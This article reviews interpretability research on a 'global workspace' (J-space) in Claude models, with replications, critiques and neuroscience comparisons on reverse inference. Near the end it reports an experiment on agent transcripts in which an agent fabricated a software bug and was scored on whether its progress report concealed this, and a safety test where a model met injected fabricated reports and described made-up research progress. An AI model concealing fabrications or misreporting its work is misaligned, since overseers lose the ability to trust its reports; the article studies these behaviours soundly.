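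The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a sum that included the steps 21 × 2 = 42 and 42 + 7 = 49, then replaced the model's representation of either 21 or 42 with that of 63. Replacing 21 changed the answer to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, and replacing 42 changed it to 70, which is 63 + 7. Later steps were therefore using these values, since otherwise both swaps should have pushed the model towards the same answer. The researchers also found a representation of "doubled". Replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

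The researchers have identified some of the intermediate quantities in the model's algorithm, but not all of it. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside J-space. The lens also doesn't show how the model doubles 21.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes the same distinction in an invited review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He says the J-lens finds a computation's variables but reveals little about how the model computes them.

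### Using one representation for many tasks

In a workspace, many different operations should be able to use the same representation. The researchers used the same swap, from France to China, on prompts about France's capital, language and continent. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that the swap would have changed at most one of these answers if Claude had stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

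The complete test was much less successful. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each and 192 trials in total. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of the 48 trials with countries, 34 of the 96 with months or animals, and none of the 48 with number words. The evidence for flexible use is therefore strong for facts about countries and patchy for the other categories.

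Most failures involved concepts that appeared only weakly in the J-lens readout before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside J-space or represent them in directions that don't match the number words. Only the first explanation would be a limitation of the workspace itself, since the second concerns how well the lens detects numbers.

### What the model can do without J-space

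According to global workspace theory, routine processing doesn't need the workspace. The clearest test of this used eight passages in languages that the text never named. For a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it processed the question. Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout in all four tasks, so its presence there didn't mean that Claude was using it.

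In another test, the length of a line appeared in J-space only when Claude was asked about it. To continue a text with lines of roughly constant width, Claude has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't change where it ended the line. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. Across 11 passages, the swap reliably changed the answers but not the line breaks.

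J-space can also matter more for avoiding a word than for saying it. The researchers gave Claude sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, which implied France, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. After they removed the "France" direction from the early workspace layers, Claude could still name France when asked to, but it became roughly five times as likely to say France when asked for a different country.

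They then removed most of what was active in J-space by ablating the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, except those for words already among the ten most likely next tokens. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that required an unspoken step fell to nearly zero. Claude could still judge sentiment and grammaticality, answer multiple-choice questions, pick the odd one out and find answers in a passage. It did much worse at completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, translating, summarising, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions, falling well below the intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems dropped less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate steps.

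Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible and automatic processing, but the results also fit a simpler division. In nearly all the tasks that survived the ablation, Claude chose among given answers or copied one from a passage, while in the impaired tasks it had to produce its own words. J-lens directions represent words the model may say later, and the ablation spared only likely next tokens, so it could have removed words that Claude needed later in its answer. The impairment on trivia supports this explanation most strongly, because trivia often requires only simple recall, which the researchers otherwise treat as automatic.

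This explanation doesn't work for the Spanish and line-length tests, where the same swap had different effects depending on the task. Those tests are better evidence of selectivity, though they involve only 19 passages. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict in advance whether a new task will need J-space. If "automatic" came to mean only "works without J-space", the claim would be true by definition.

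### Where J-space works and how much it holds

J-space contains little of interest in roughly the first third of the network. From about layer 38 to layer 92, the J-lens shows concepts that persist from one token to the next and often differ from the word the model is about to say. In the last few layers, it mostly shows the next token. The evidence for these boundaries comes largely from the lens, which might simply be unable to read the early layers. However, when the researchers gave the model inputs halfway between two concepts, the activations began to settle sharply on one of them at around layer 38, even in a measurement that didn't use the lens.

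*J-Space* estimates capacity by counting how many J-lens directions improved a reconstruction of the activation by more than random directions did. The median was about 25 in the middle layers. The J-space component never explained more than 10% of an activation's variance beyond what random directions explained. As *J-Space* notes, this doesn't mean that J-space takes up 10% of the model's dimensions or holds 10% of its information.

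Several directions can also belong to one idea, so 25 directions can represent fewer than 25 separate thoughts. When Claude processed a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in J-space at any time across the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words shared a category, nearly all 80 on the list were in J-space once Claude had read the first few, including those it hadn't reached yet. Claude was apparently representing the category through its members.

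To test for broadcasting, the researchers looked at how J-lens directions spread between layers and between token positions. In the workspace layers, the feed-forward steps amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Some amplification is expected because the lens selects directions for their effects on later layers.

Some of the evidence that content spreads across positions comes from switching off attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that copy J-lens directions most strongly and accurately. After they switched these off, Claude reported injected thoughts in 9% of trials instead of 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers didn't reduce its reports. In ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed Claude's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared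 with 2% for random heads. So a small group of heads seems to carry reportable content forward to later positions.

### Limits of the lens and of the claim

The J-lens has one direction for each token, so it has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens. For example, "blackmail" shows up only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this by averaging activations from passages that lead up to a chosen word. With this method, replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the nationality Claude gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the method needs a list of words in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early.

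A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could be part of many different thoughts. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and they haven't measured how often this happens. They also don't know how the model selects what enters J-space.

The researchers describe the J-lens as an approximate and incomplete way to find whatever workspace the model has. They found no clearly separate specialised processors in the model, which is one reason they claim only that it shares part of the brain's architecture.

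Nanda accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but takes no firm position on whether it resembles a global workspace. The working memory claim doesn't depend on any theory of the brain. When a model processes the name Michael Jordan, it helps to retrieve "basketball" early, even though a later question may not be about sport. Many later steps may need that fact, and they can all use it if the model represents it in a consistent direction. Some of those steps involve outputting "basketball", so a method based on future words should find roughly the right direction. If this reasoning is correct, any capable language model should have something like J-space, whether or not it resembles the brain in other ways.

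### Replications on other models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tested this on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They computed the J-lens from 25 passages instead of a thousand, which should make little difference, since Gurnee and colleagues had found that even ten passages worked nearly as well. Nanda says the core claims replicated, but the results of the individual tests were mixed:

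| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Dividing the layers into bands | Similar pattern, but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Unspoken concepts in prompts in other languages | Replicated for both reading and swapping |
| Unspoken concepts in prompts with typing errors | Replicated |
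| Unspoken associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked high, so the team counts it as a success |
| Facts that require an unspoken step | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The result for unspoken steps matters most, because the timing of those swaps was part of the evidence that Claude reasons through J-space. Nanda suspects that Qwen could answer only easy questions, where the intermediate concept and the answer have closely related representations, as France and Paris do. A swap can then change the answer without changing a step of reasoning. The failures with rhymes and arithmetic might be due to mistakes by the team or to a weaker model. Even so, the replication is better evidence that readable intermediate concepts exist than that they play a role in reasoning.

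The team also noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the readout for ambiguous sentences, such as puns. Pushing activations away from those tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise the puns. The finding is preliminary, and the team selected the prompts by hand, but it suggests that a vocabulary with longer phrases can reveal concepts that don't appear in English tokens.

Several other projects have reproduced the readouts. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* shows "spiders" at the top of a Qwen model's readout for the spider question. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applied the lens to nine models that process both images and text, with up to 32 billion parameters. In all nine, the model's final answer became readable mainly within the estimated workspace layers. This is weak support, because the researchers used the readouts to help estimate where those layers were. However,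 *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much older and smaller model.

*JLence*, an independent reproduction on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, tested more of the interventions. Swapping France for China changed the answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, as it had in Claude. But in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the same swap also changed the answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing, with a probability of 72%. The swap seems to have replaced something closer to "European country" than to "France". This didn't happen in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, so model size alone doesn't explain it.

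The same project found no selectivity. Swapping Spanish for French changed the model's answer about the language, but also made the model continue the passage in French. In the Gemma model, removing J-space directions lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for random directions. Performance on automatic tasks fell by 17.4% when J-space directions were removed and by 42.9% when random directions were removed.

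*JLence* attributes these failures to the models' size and to its simpler way of identifying J-space, which in the Gemma test was a fixed set of 40 directions rather than the ones active at each position. Either explanation could be right, and the models are far smaller than Claude. But selectivity is what distinguishes a workspace from representations that the model uses for everything, and Nanda's team didn't report testing it. The positive evidence for selectivity therefore comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models.

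## How far the reported workspace matches the brain's

Gurnee and colleagues mostly tested what J-space does. Claude can report the contents of J-space, reason with them and use them for different tasks, much as people can with the contents of the brain's workspace. But global workspace theory also describes a mechanism that produces these abilities. A model could have the abilities without that mechanism, just as the two adding machines reach the same sum by different steps.

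Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed the neuronal version of the theory with the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux. In this version, the brain's specialised processors work in parallel and largely in isolation. Neurons link them through long-range connections, which are densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. These neurons amplify a selected piece of information, keep it active and send it to all the processors.

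Dehaene and Naccache find many parallels between Claude and the brain, including how little information gets into J-space and the role J-space plays in deliberate reasoning. They also list differences, mainly in how information enters, how much fits, whether the workspace has its own neurons and whether its activity loops back on itself. They discussed the work with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026. Partly in response, the team ran new analyses that at least partly answer some of the objections.

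### Sudden entry

The theory's most distinctive prediction is ignition. When a person becomes aware of a stimulus, brain activity jumps after about 250 milliseconds into a strong, widespread state that sustains itself. A stimulus too weak to notice causes only a local wave of activity that soon dies away. At the threshold, the same stimulus can produce either outcome from one presentation to the next, with little in between. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown this all-or-none entry in J-space.

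Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model ambiguous inputs. A transformer begins by turning each token into a vector, and they blended the vectors of two countries, A and B:

*e* = (1 − α)*e*<sub>B</sub> + α*e*<sub>A</sub>

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and raised α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the activation *h* had moved along the straight line from its value for pure B to its value for pure A:

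share = (*h*(α) − *h*(0)) · (*h*(1) − *h*(0)) / ‖*h*(1) − *h*(0)‖²

A share of 0 means B and 1 means A. If a layer passed on the mixture unchanged, a blend with α = 0.3 would give a share of about 0.3. The early layers behaved roughly like this. From about layer 38 of 100, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and switched between them at a threshold.

The researchers also looked at the most ambiguous blend for each pair. In early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the network, the share for the J-space part of the activation was near 0 for some sentences and near 1 for others, while the share for the rest of the activation was often still in between. In later layers, both shares were near 0 or 1.

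This shows that Claude settles on one interpretation, and that J-space settles somewhat earlier than the rest, but it falls short of ignition as the theory describes it. Ignition concerns whether a faint stimulus enters the workspace at all, whereas Claude only had to settle which of two countries the input meant. A person can also respond differently to the same stimulus on different occasions, while the split in Claude was between different sentences, since a model produces practically the same activations each time it processes the same input.

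Abrupt commitment may also be common in neural networks. Gurnee and colleagues cite Janiak and colleagues, who found that middle-layer activations stay stable as an input changes and then switch sharply. In Claude, the activation outside J-space eventually switched sharply too, so a sharp switch alone doesn't indicate a workspace.

### Capacity and competition

Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory at three or four items, while J-space holds about 25 active directions or around six unrelated words. But the theory depends more on competition than on the exact number. Representations compete for the workspace, and only one can receive attention at a time. This is why people concentrating on something can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit, or perceive a second stimulus hundreds of milliseconds late.

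There is some evidence of competition in Claude. When a list switched from animals to colours, a single colour word removed most of the animals from the J-lens readout. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category stayed in the readout throughout its own block and disappeared within the first few words of the next. New content therefore seems to displace old content, rather than the old content simply fading.

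The researchers also asked the model to think about two things while copying a sentence. Citrus fruits and farm animals hardly interfered with each other. At tokens where one topic was among the top ten words in the readout, the other was too 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control that measured the two topics in separate prompts. For citrus fruits and the sum 3² − 2, the figure was 9%, compared with 29% in the control. The topic and the answer tended to appear at different tokens, and the answer was affected more. The answer came close to the top of the readout in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the only task.

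Working something out seems to exclude other content from the workspace, but holding a topic in mind doesn't. If the workspace had room for only one representation, both should have caused interference. Dehaene and Naccache accept that J-space has limited capacity but say it's still unclear whether its limits resemble the human ones.

### Neurons and loops

The theory predicts that the workspace consists of particular neurons, with long connections and a particular distribution in the brain, whereas J-space has no units of its own. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the brain might also use overlapping patterns in shared neurons, and there are hints of this in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of macaques, but they think physical constraints probably favoured dedicated cells. They regard the difference as a detail of implementation, or hardware in Marr's terms.

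The model's lack of loops is a more serious difference. In the brain, loops between cortical areas, and between the cortex and the thalamus, keep information active in the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache reply that successive layers and successive tokens can partly stand in for loops. Gurnee and colleagues agree, but acknowledge that once the model runs out of layers, it has to write intermediate results as tokens, which carry far less information than activations. A person can keep developing a thought indefinitely without putting it into words.

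A transformer also has less need than the brain to keep information active. Its attention steps can retrieve representations from earlier tokens intact, while human working memory degrades within seconds. The small transformer that learned to gate its memory could likewise retrieve every earlier symbol. J-space may therefore not maintain information after the stimulus has gone, which is one of the main functions of the brain's workspace. Some neuroscientists think the brain also stores items silently, in temporary changes to its synapses, and reactivates them when needed. If they are right, the difference is smaller, but Gurnee and colleagues still expect transformers to rely on storing information silently and retrieving it when needed much more than people do.

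### Tests borrowed from human experiments

Dehaene and Naccache suggested giving Claude the tests they use to study conscious processing in people. In one, people try not to say a word they have just been shown. A word that appears too briefly for people to notice can still make them more likely to say it. Deliberately saying something else is harder, because they have to know which word to avoid.

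Gurnee and colleagues based the test with croissants and the Louvre on this idea. They used 63 sentences, each implying a concept that Claude could reliably name when asked to and reliably avoid when asked for something else. Removing the concept's J-lens direction from layers 38 to 54 barely affected naming, but Claude failed to avoid the concept about five times as often. Removing it from layers 75 to 92 made Claude less likely to say the concept under both instructions. As a control, they changed another concept of the same kind by an equal amount in the early layers, which affected avoidance significantly less.

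When Claude has to avoid saying "France", removing the "France" direction in the early layers makes it more likely to say the word, seemingly because Claude needs the representation to avoid it. This is one of the best results in the paper, because the definition of the J-lens suggests the opposite. The "France" direction is the one that makes Claude more likely to say "France", so removing it should make that answer less likely, as it does in the late layers. Dehaene and Naccache compare the early-layer result to the prefrontal cortex suppressing a strong automatic response. The comparison is reasonable as a description of function, but the test doesn't show how Claude suppresses the word.

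Another test concerns delayed associations. If a tone and a puff of air overlap, people can learn that the tone predicts the puff without being aware that it does. If a gap of a second or two separates them, learning the association seems to require awareness, presumably because people have to keep the tone in mind. Lindsey proposed an equivalent test in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", and the number of words between them varies. According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results show that ablating J-space impairs the model's completions when the gap is long but not when the two words are adjacent.

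The paper gives no figures for this result and mentions no control with random directions. A longer gap could make the task harder, so almost any damage might affect it more. The parallel with the brain is also inexact, because attention can reach back to "violin" directly across any number of words, so the model doesn't have to keep the word active during the gap.

Dehaene and Naccache also look for self-monitoring, which they consider a separate requirement for conscious processing. They point out that after Claude failed to keep a forbidden thought out of J-space, "damn" appeared in the readout. This suggests that the model registers its failure but doesn't show that it uses the signal to correct itself.

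### A set, a stream or a workspace

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness and moral status in AI systems, wrote another of the invited commentaries. Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that readers might take "global workspace" to mean:

- *Privileged set*: the model can report some representations, reason with them and use them flexibly.
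- *Privileged stream*: these representations also form a unified whole, for example because the same mechanisms control what enters and what effects it has.
- *Workspace*: the stream also has the structure that the theory describes. A limited store connects specialised modules, its current contents influence what enters next, and every module receives the same information.

They consider the evidence for a privileged set strong, because changing these representations changes what Claude reports and concludes. But the representations in that set may not form a single stream. Some might be accessible because they help with arithmetic, for instance, and others because they help with creative writing, with little influence on each other. The J-lens would find both kinds, since both can lead to words. It would also tend to find directions with unusually wide effects, even if each produced those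 effects in a different way.

The limited capacity of J-space would be evidence for a stream, but J-space only approximates whatever workspace the model has. A concept with no single-token name can be active without being counted, so the real capacity could be larger. The arithmetic results show that earlier contents affect later ones, as when 21 leads to 42, but not that everything in the workspace jointly influences what comes next.

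The attention heads that copy J-lens directions are a possible shared mechanism. When Gurnee and colleagues switched them off, 67% of the top 25 words in the readout remained in the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because the heads were selected by average scores and might carry only parts of J-space.

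Another reason for doubt is that the swaps usually worked for countries but failed for number words. Different kinds of content may be accessible in different ways, although the lens may simply have the wrong directions for numbers.

The evidence is weakest for a full workspace. The model has no clearly separate modules, so it's hard to say what sending information to all modules would mean. Gurnee and colleagues found that many parts of the model read from J-space. They divided a set of feature directions into six equal groups by how closely each direction aligned with J-space, then matched each neuron's input weights to the most similar direction. In the early workspace layers, the most closely aligned group accounted for up to 42% of the neurons, compared with about 17% expected by chance. This is evidence that J-space has wide influence, but the theory makes the stronger claim that every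 processor receives the same contents.

Butlin and colleagues still accept the term "global workspace". They point out that the modular picture is contested even for the brain, so a model could differ less from real brains than from the theory, or match the theory perfectly without matching the brain. They treat whether Claude has experiences as a separate question and remain highly uncertain about it.

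### Does the lens find only what it was designed to find?

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (The Intrinsic Perspective), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that the method largely guarantees the result. He describes the J-lens as a mathematical measure of reportability, so whatever it finds will be reportable. He thinks most of the other properties naturally accompany reportability, because information that a model can report will tend to be useful for reasoning and to affect later layers, and a model that receives an ambiguous input has to settle on some interpretation. He adds that even the simpler logit lens captures "much of the workspace-like structure", as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

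Hoel mainly objects to using these findings to argue that Claude might be conscious. A theory that equates consciousness with the availability of information for report can't be tested, because no experiment can find one without the other. This objection is weaker against a claim about how Claude works. The claim that J-space is selective is falsifiable, because it would have been wrong if swapping Spanish for French had made Claude continue the passage in French. The swap did have that effect in the smaller models that the JLence project tested, so the claim may be false of some models.

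The strongest replies to Hoel are results that reportability doesn't predict. In the language and line-length tests, for example, the same swap affected some tasks but not others. In the avoidance test, removing a word's direction made Claude more likely to say the word. The broad ablation is a weaker reply because, as Hoel's account would predict, many of the tasks it impaired required Claude to produce its own words.

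If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then training it on what to say when interrupted should change how it behaves when nobody interrupts. Gurnee and colleagues also tested this prediction, by training Claude Haiku 4.5 to respond with ethical reflections when asked to reflect in the middle of a task. They then gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. On a scale where 0 means admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training.

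Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection brought the trained model's score back up to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25. In a second test, which measured deception in role-play, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the improvement. These results support a link between what a model is disposed to say and how it behaves, which the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee. But Nanda considers them weak evidence for the paper's main claims, because several other theories of how language models work could have led to the same experiment.

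### Are the three bands missing in open models?

Hoel takes the evidence from comparing layers more seriously. Gurnee and colleagues compared every pair of layers in Sonnet 4.5 using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the J-lens directions. The layers formed three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle block and a small block at the end. The researchers call these the sensory, workspace and motor layers. Hoel argues that such blocks would be real evidence of a space whose contents stay comparable from layer to layer, because the method calculates a separate Jacobian for each layer and so doesn't guarantee that blocks will appear.

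The method does guarantee some of the pattern. Neighbouring layers have similar Jacobians because they share nearly all the computation that follows, and the last layers have to approach the format of the output. But neither fact explains a sharp boundary a third of the way through the layers. The researchers exclude the last layers from the workspace because the readout there mostly matches the output. Hoel objects to this too, and the researchers admit the judgement was "somewhat post-hoc".

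Hoel then presents an analysis of a range of open models in which the sharp three-part pattern doesn't appear. Hoel credits it only to someone at Prime Intellect, an AI company, and doesn't want to rely on it too heavily because, Hoel says, it appears to use Anthropic's code but isn't an exact replication. However, Nanda's team found something similar in Qwen 3.6 27B, where the middle of the network consisted of two or three overlapping bands. Gurnee and colleagues themselves note that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that showing only a sample of the layers makes them look sharper than they are.

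The sharp version of the three-part structure therefore doesn't seem to be a general feature of language models. Hoel uses this to argue against inferring that Claude is conscious. If a theory predicts that Claude is conscious because it has a workspace, then models that give much the same reports without the structure cast doubt on the prediction. A similar argument would apply to computation if the open models were as good as Claude at reasoning without writing out the steps, but having similar conversations doesn't show that they are. Nanda suspects that Qwen could reason this way only on easy questions.

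Gradual transitions also don't rule out a shared format, since overlapping bands can still pass information to one another. Lens statistics can also be misleading in small models. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens seemed to do best at 7 of 11 layers under one scoring method, but its top readouts across all the prompts were only nine filler words. The replicators traced this to a few dimensions with extremely large values. A similar problem could distort a comparison between layers.

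The evidence that doesn't use the lens is more useful here. Claude's activations began to reflect a single interpretation of an ambiguous input at about the layer where the middle block starts. A measurement based only on the weights also shows a brief change around that layer in how the model's neurons connect to its attention heads. Both results suggest that the early boundary is real in Claude, but they don't show that the layers after it form a single workspace.

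### A working memory, whatever the brain does

Nanda accepts that the model has a working memory but considers the comparison with a global workspace the least interesting of the paper's claims. Nanda also isn't convinced of every detail Gurnee and colleagues report about the memory's structure. The workspace hypothesis seemed to Nanda to make useful predictions, but it's easy to read too much into an interpretation made after the results are in.

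Nanda compares the memory's shared format to the clear interfaces between the parts of a well-designed program. If only one part of a model uses what another produces, the two don't need that format. This could explain why Claude breaks lines without J-space but uses it to answer questions about line length. We would then expect an efficient network to use J-space selectively, whether or not it resembles the brain.

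Dehaene and Naccache's compatible explanation is that a global workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible processing. If brains and models both arrived at it because they face this problem, we should expect them to share functions, but we have less reason to expect them to share the steps that produce those functions. The differences in loops and memory suggest that at least some steps differ.

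The working memory can be useful to researchers whether or not it matches the brain's. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and described made-up research progress instead. The J-lens readout included "fake", "fraud" and "injection", which suggests that Claude had taken the reports for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through the text it reads. Nanda had not thought of that explanation on first reading the transcript. Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives and to be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them, but would like to use it to audit Google's Gemini models.

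## What brain imaging teaches about inferring a process from activity

When the J-lens readout for Claude included "fraud" and "injection", researchers took this as a sign that Claude suspected a prompt injection. They saw activity that usually goes with a certain process and concluded that the process had occurred. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and they have spent about twenty years working out when to trust it. Most claims that a language model does something brain-like also start from observed activity, so they can be unreliable in the same ways.

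### Broca's area and Bayes' rule

*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) sets out the usual argument in three steps. A brain area was active during a task. In earlier studies, the same area was active when people used a certain mental process. Therefore, people doing this task were using that process. The conclusion doesn't follow, because other processes might activate the area too. For example, researchers found that a part of the brain associated with reward was more active in rats when they suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

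Reverse inference can still provide some evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. If *X* is the process and *Z* is the activity, then

P(*X* | *Z*) = P(*Z* | *X*) P(*X*) / [P(*Z* | *X*) P(*X*) + P(*Z* | not *X*) P(not *X*)]

P(*X*) is the prior, the probability we give the process before looking at the brain, and P(*X* | *Z*) is the probability after seeing that the area is active. P(*X* | *Z*) depends on the prior and on how selective the area is, meaning how much more often it's active with the process than without it.

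Poldrack used the formula to test a common inference, that activity in Broca's area means a person is using language. The BrainMap database then held 3,222 comparisons between experimental conditions, from 749 papers. Poldrack counted how many of them reported activity in a cube of tissue 20 millimetres wide, in the part of the left frontal lobe that includes Broca's area:

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
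|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The area was active in 166 / 869 = 19.1% of the language comparisons and 199 / 2,353 = 8.5% of the others. If language and no language were equally likely beforehand, activity raises the probability of language from 0.50 to

0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

The ratio of the two rates, about 2.3, is called the Bayes factor. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

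The prior should also be lower than even odds because, as Poldrack points out, researchers mostly use reverse inference when they didn't design the task to involve the process. With a prior of 0.2, the same activity raises the probability only to 0.36. A lack of activity is weak evidence against language processing, because 81% of the language comparisons reported no activity in this area.

Smaller areas were more selective. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Broca's area, as researchers usually draw it, has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube. But the database's categories are coarse. People may talk to themselves during a task that the database doesn't label as language, which would make the area look less selective than it is.

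Software now does this calculation for thousands of terms at once. *Systems-level decoding reveals the cognitive and behavioral profile* used a tool with about 3,000 terms taken from the abstracts of published studies. Some, such as "working memory", name a mental process, but others, such as "relied", don't. It set the prior to 0.5 for every term, which makes the terms easier to compare, but the result is no longer the probability that a process took place in a particular experiment. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* warns about the related mistake of assuming that a high *z*-score shows a strong link or a valid reverse inference. The Neurosynth database gives a *z*-score of 5.39 for the link between reward and one location in the prefrontal cortex. That is good evidence that a link exists, but with enough studies, even a small difference between two rates produces a high score.

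### The same calculation for a language model

Interpretability researchers often label a feature (a unit or direction in a model's activations) by the kind of text that activates it. Suppose a feature is active on 60% of passages in which someone has a false belief and on 3% of other passages. These invented rates give a Bayes factor of 20, which would make the feature far more selective than Broca's area. If one passage in 20 involves a false belief, the prior odds are 1 to 19. When the feature is active, the odds become 20 to 19, so the probability that the passage involves a false belief is 0.51.

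This conclusion is only about the text. To conclude that the model is working out what someone believes, as a person would, we also need to know how often it does that when it reads such a passage. It might instead use a pattern in the wording, such as "thinks" followed by "but actually". Suppose it works out the belief in half of these passages and never in other text, and the feature is equally active in both halves. Then, when the feature is active, the probability that the model is working out a belief is about 0.26. Researchers can measure the first two rates by running more text through the model, but the one-half is a guess about the process they want to establish.

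A probe has the same problem, and a powerful probe can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, imagines a mind-reader who knows German examining someone who can't recognise German verbs. By combining the person's responses to different strings of letters, the mind-reader could find a pattern that occurs whenever the person sees a verb. The person still wouldn't know what a German verb looks like, because the knowledge is in the mind-reader's way of combining the responses. Goedecke advises trusting a pattern only if strengthening or weakening it changes the model's behaviour. The concept swaps in Claude do change its behaviour, but the model could still use the swapped representations in a process unlike the human one.

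Researchers can also learn about processes from activity without assigning a process to each area, which Henson (2006) calls forward inference. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* explains how this can help decide between a theory that two tasks involve the same processes and a theory that they differ in at least one. If the two tasks produce different patterns of activity, this supports the second theory. The comparison of Claude's line-breaking with its answers about line length has this form, since numbers appeared in the J-lens readout only when Claude answered about line length.

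Forward inference assumes that, within the comparison, the same process doesn't occur in two different places. It also depends on the theories it compares, and both might be wrong. It can therefore support the claim that Claude processes two tasks differently, but supporting a claim about the brain would require a brain-like theory and a rival theory that predict different activity in the model.

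### A dead salmon in the scanner

An analysis can also find activity that isn't there. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to decide what emotion each person was feeling.

They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, separately for each of 8,064 voxels. Sixteen voxels showed a significant difference at *p* < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. A threshold of 0.001 means that a voxel with no real response has a one in a thousand chance of passing. For the whole salmon, the expected number of false positives is

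8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8

If the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or about 99.97%. Sixteen is twice the expected number of about eight, but neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives tend to cluster and their number varies a lot from scan to scan. A typical human scan has about 130,000 voxels, which would give 130 false positives on average.

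The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% across all 8,064 voxels would require a threshold of 0.05 / 8,064, or about 1 in 160,000, for each voxel. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict methods. One limits the chance of any false positive while allowing for the similarity of neighbouring voxels, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. No voxel passed with either method, even with the limit relaxed to 25%.

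Most researchers already made such corrections. In a later journal article about the salmon, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that 193 of 260 fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 used them, but only 9 of 42 studies at one conference poster session did.

A language model has as many units to test as a brain scan has voxels. The localiser for language units compares 131,072 units in Llama 3 8B, so about 131 would pass a significance threshold of 0.001 by chance. A model's activations contain no scanner noise, but the choice of sentences still introduces chance variation. The studies of language units avoid the error that the dead salmon study demonstrated, because their main evidence comes from ablations rather than the scores. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also ran a control with randomly assigned labels, which gave roughly the null result it should.

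*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers face a harder problem than the false positives in the dead salmon scan, which standard statistical corrections could fix. They can often find several incompatible explanations that fit the same activations, and more data wouldn't necessarily help them choose.

### Selecting and measuring with the same data

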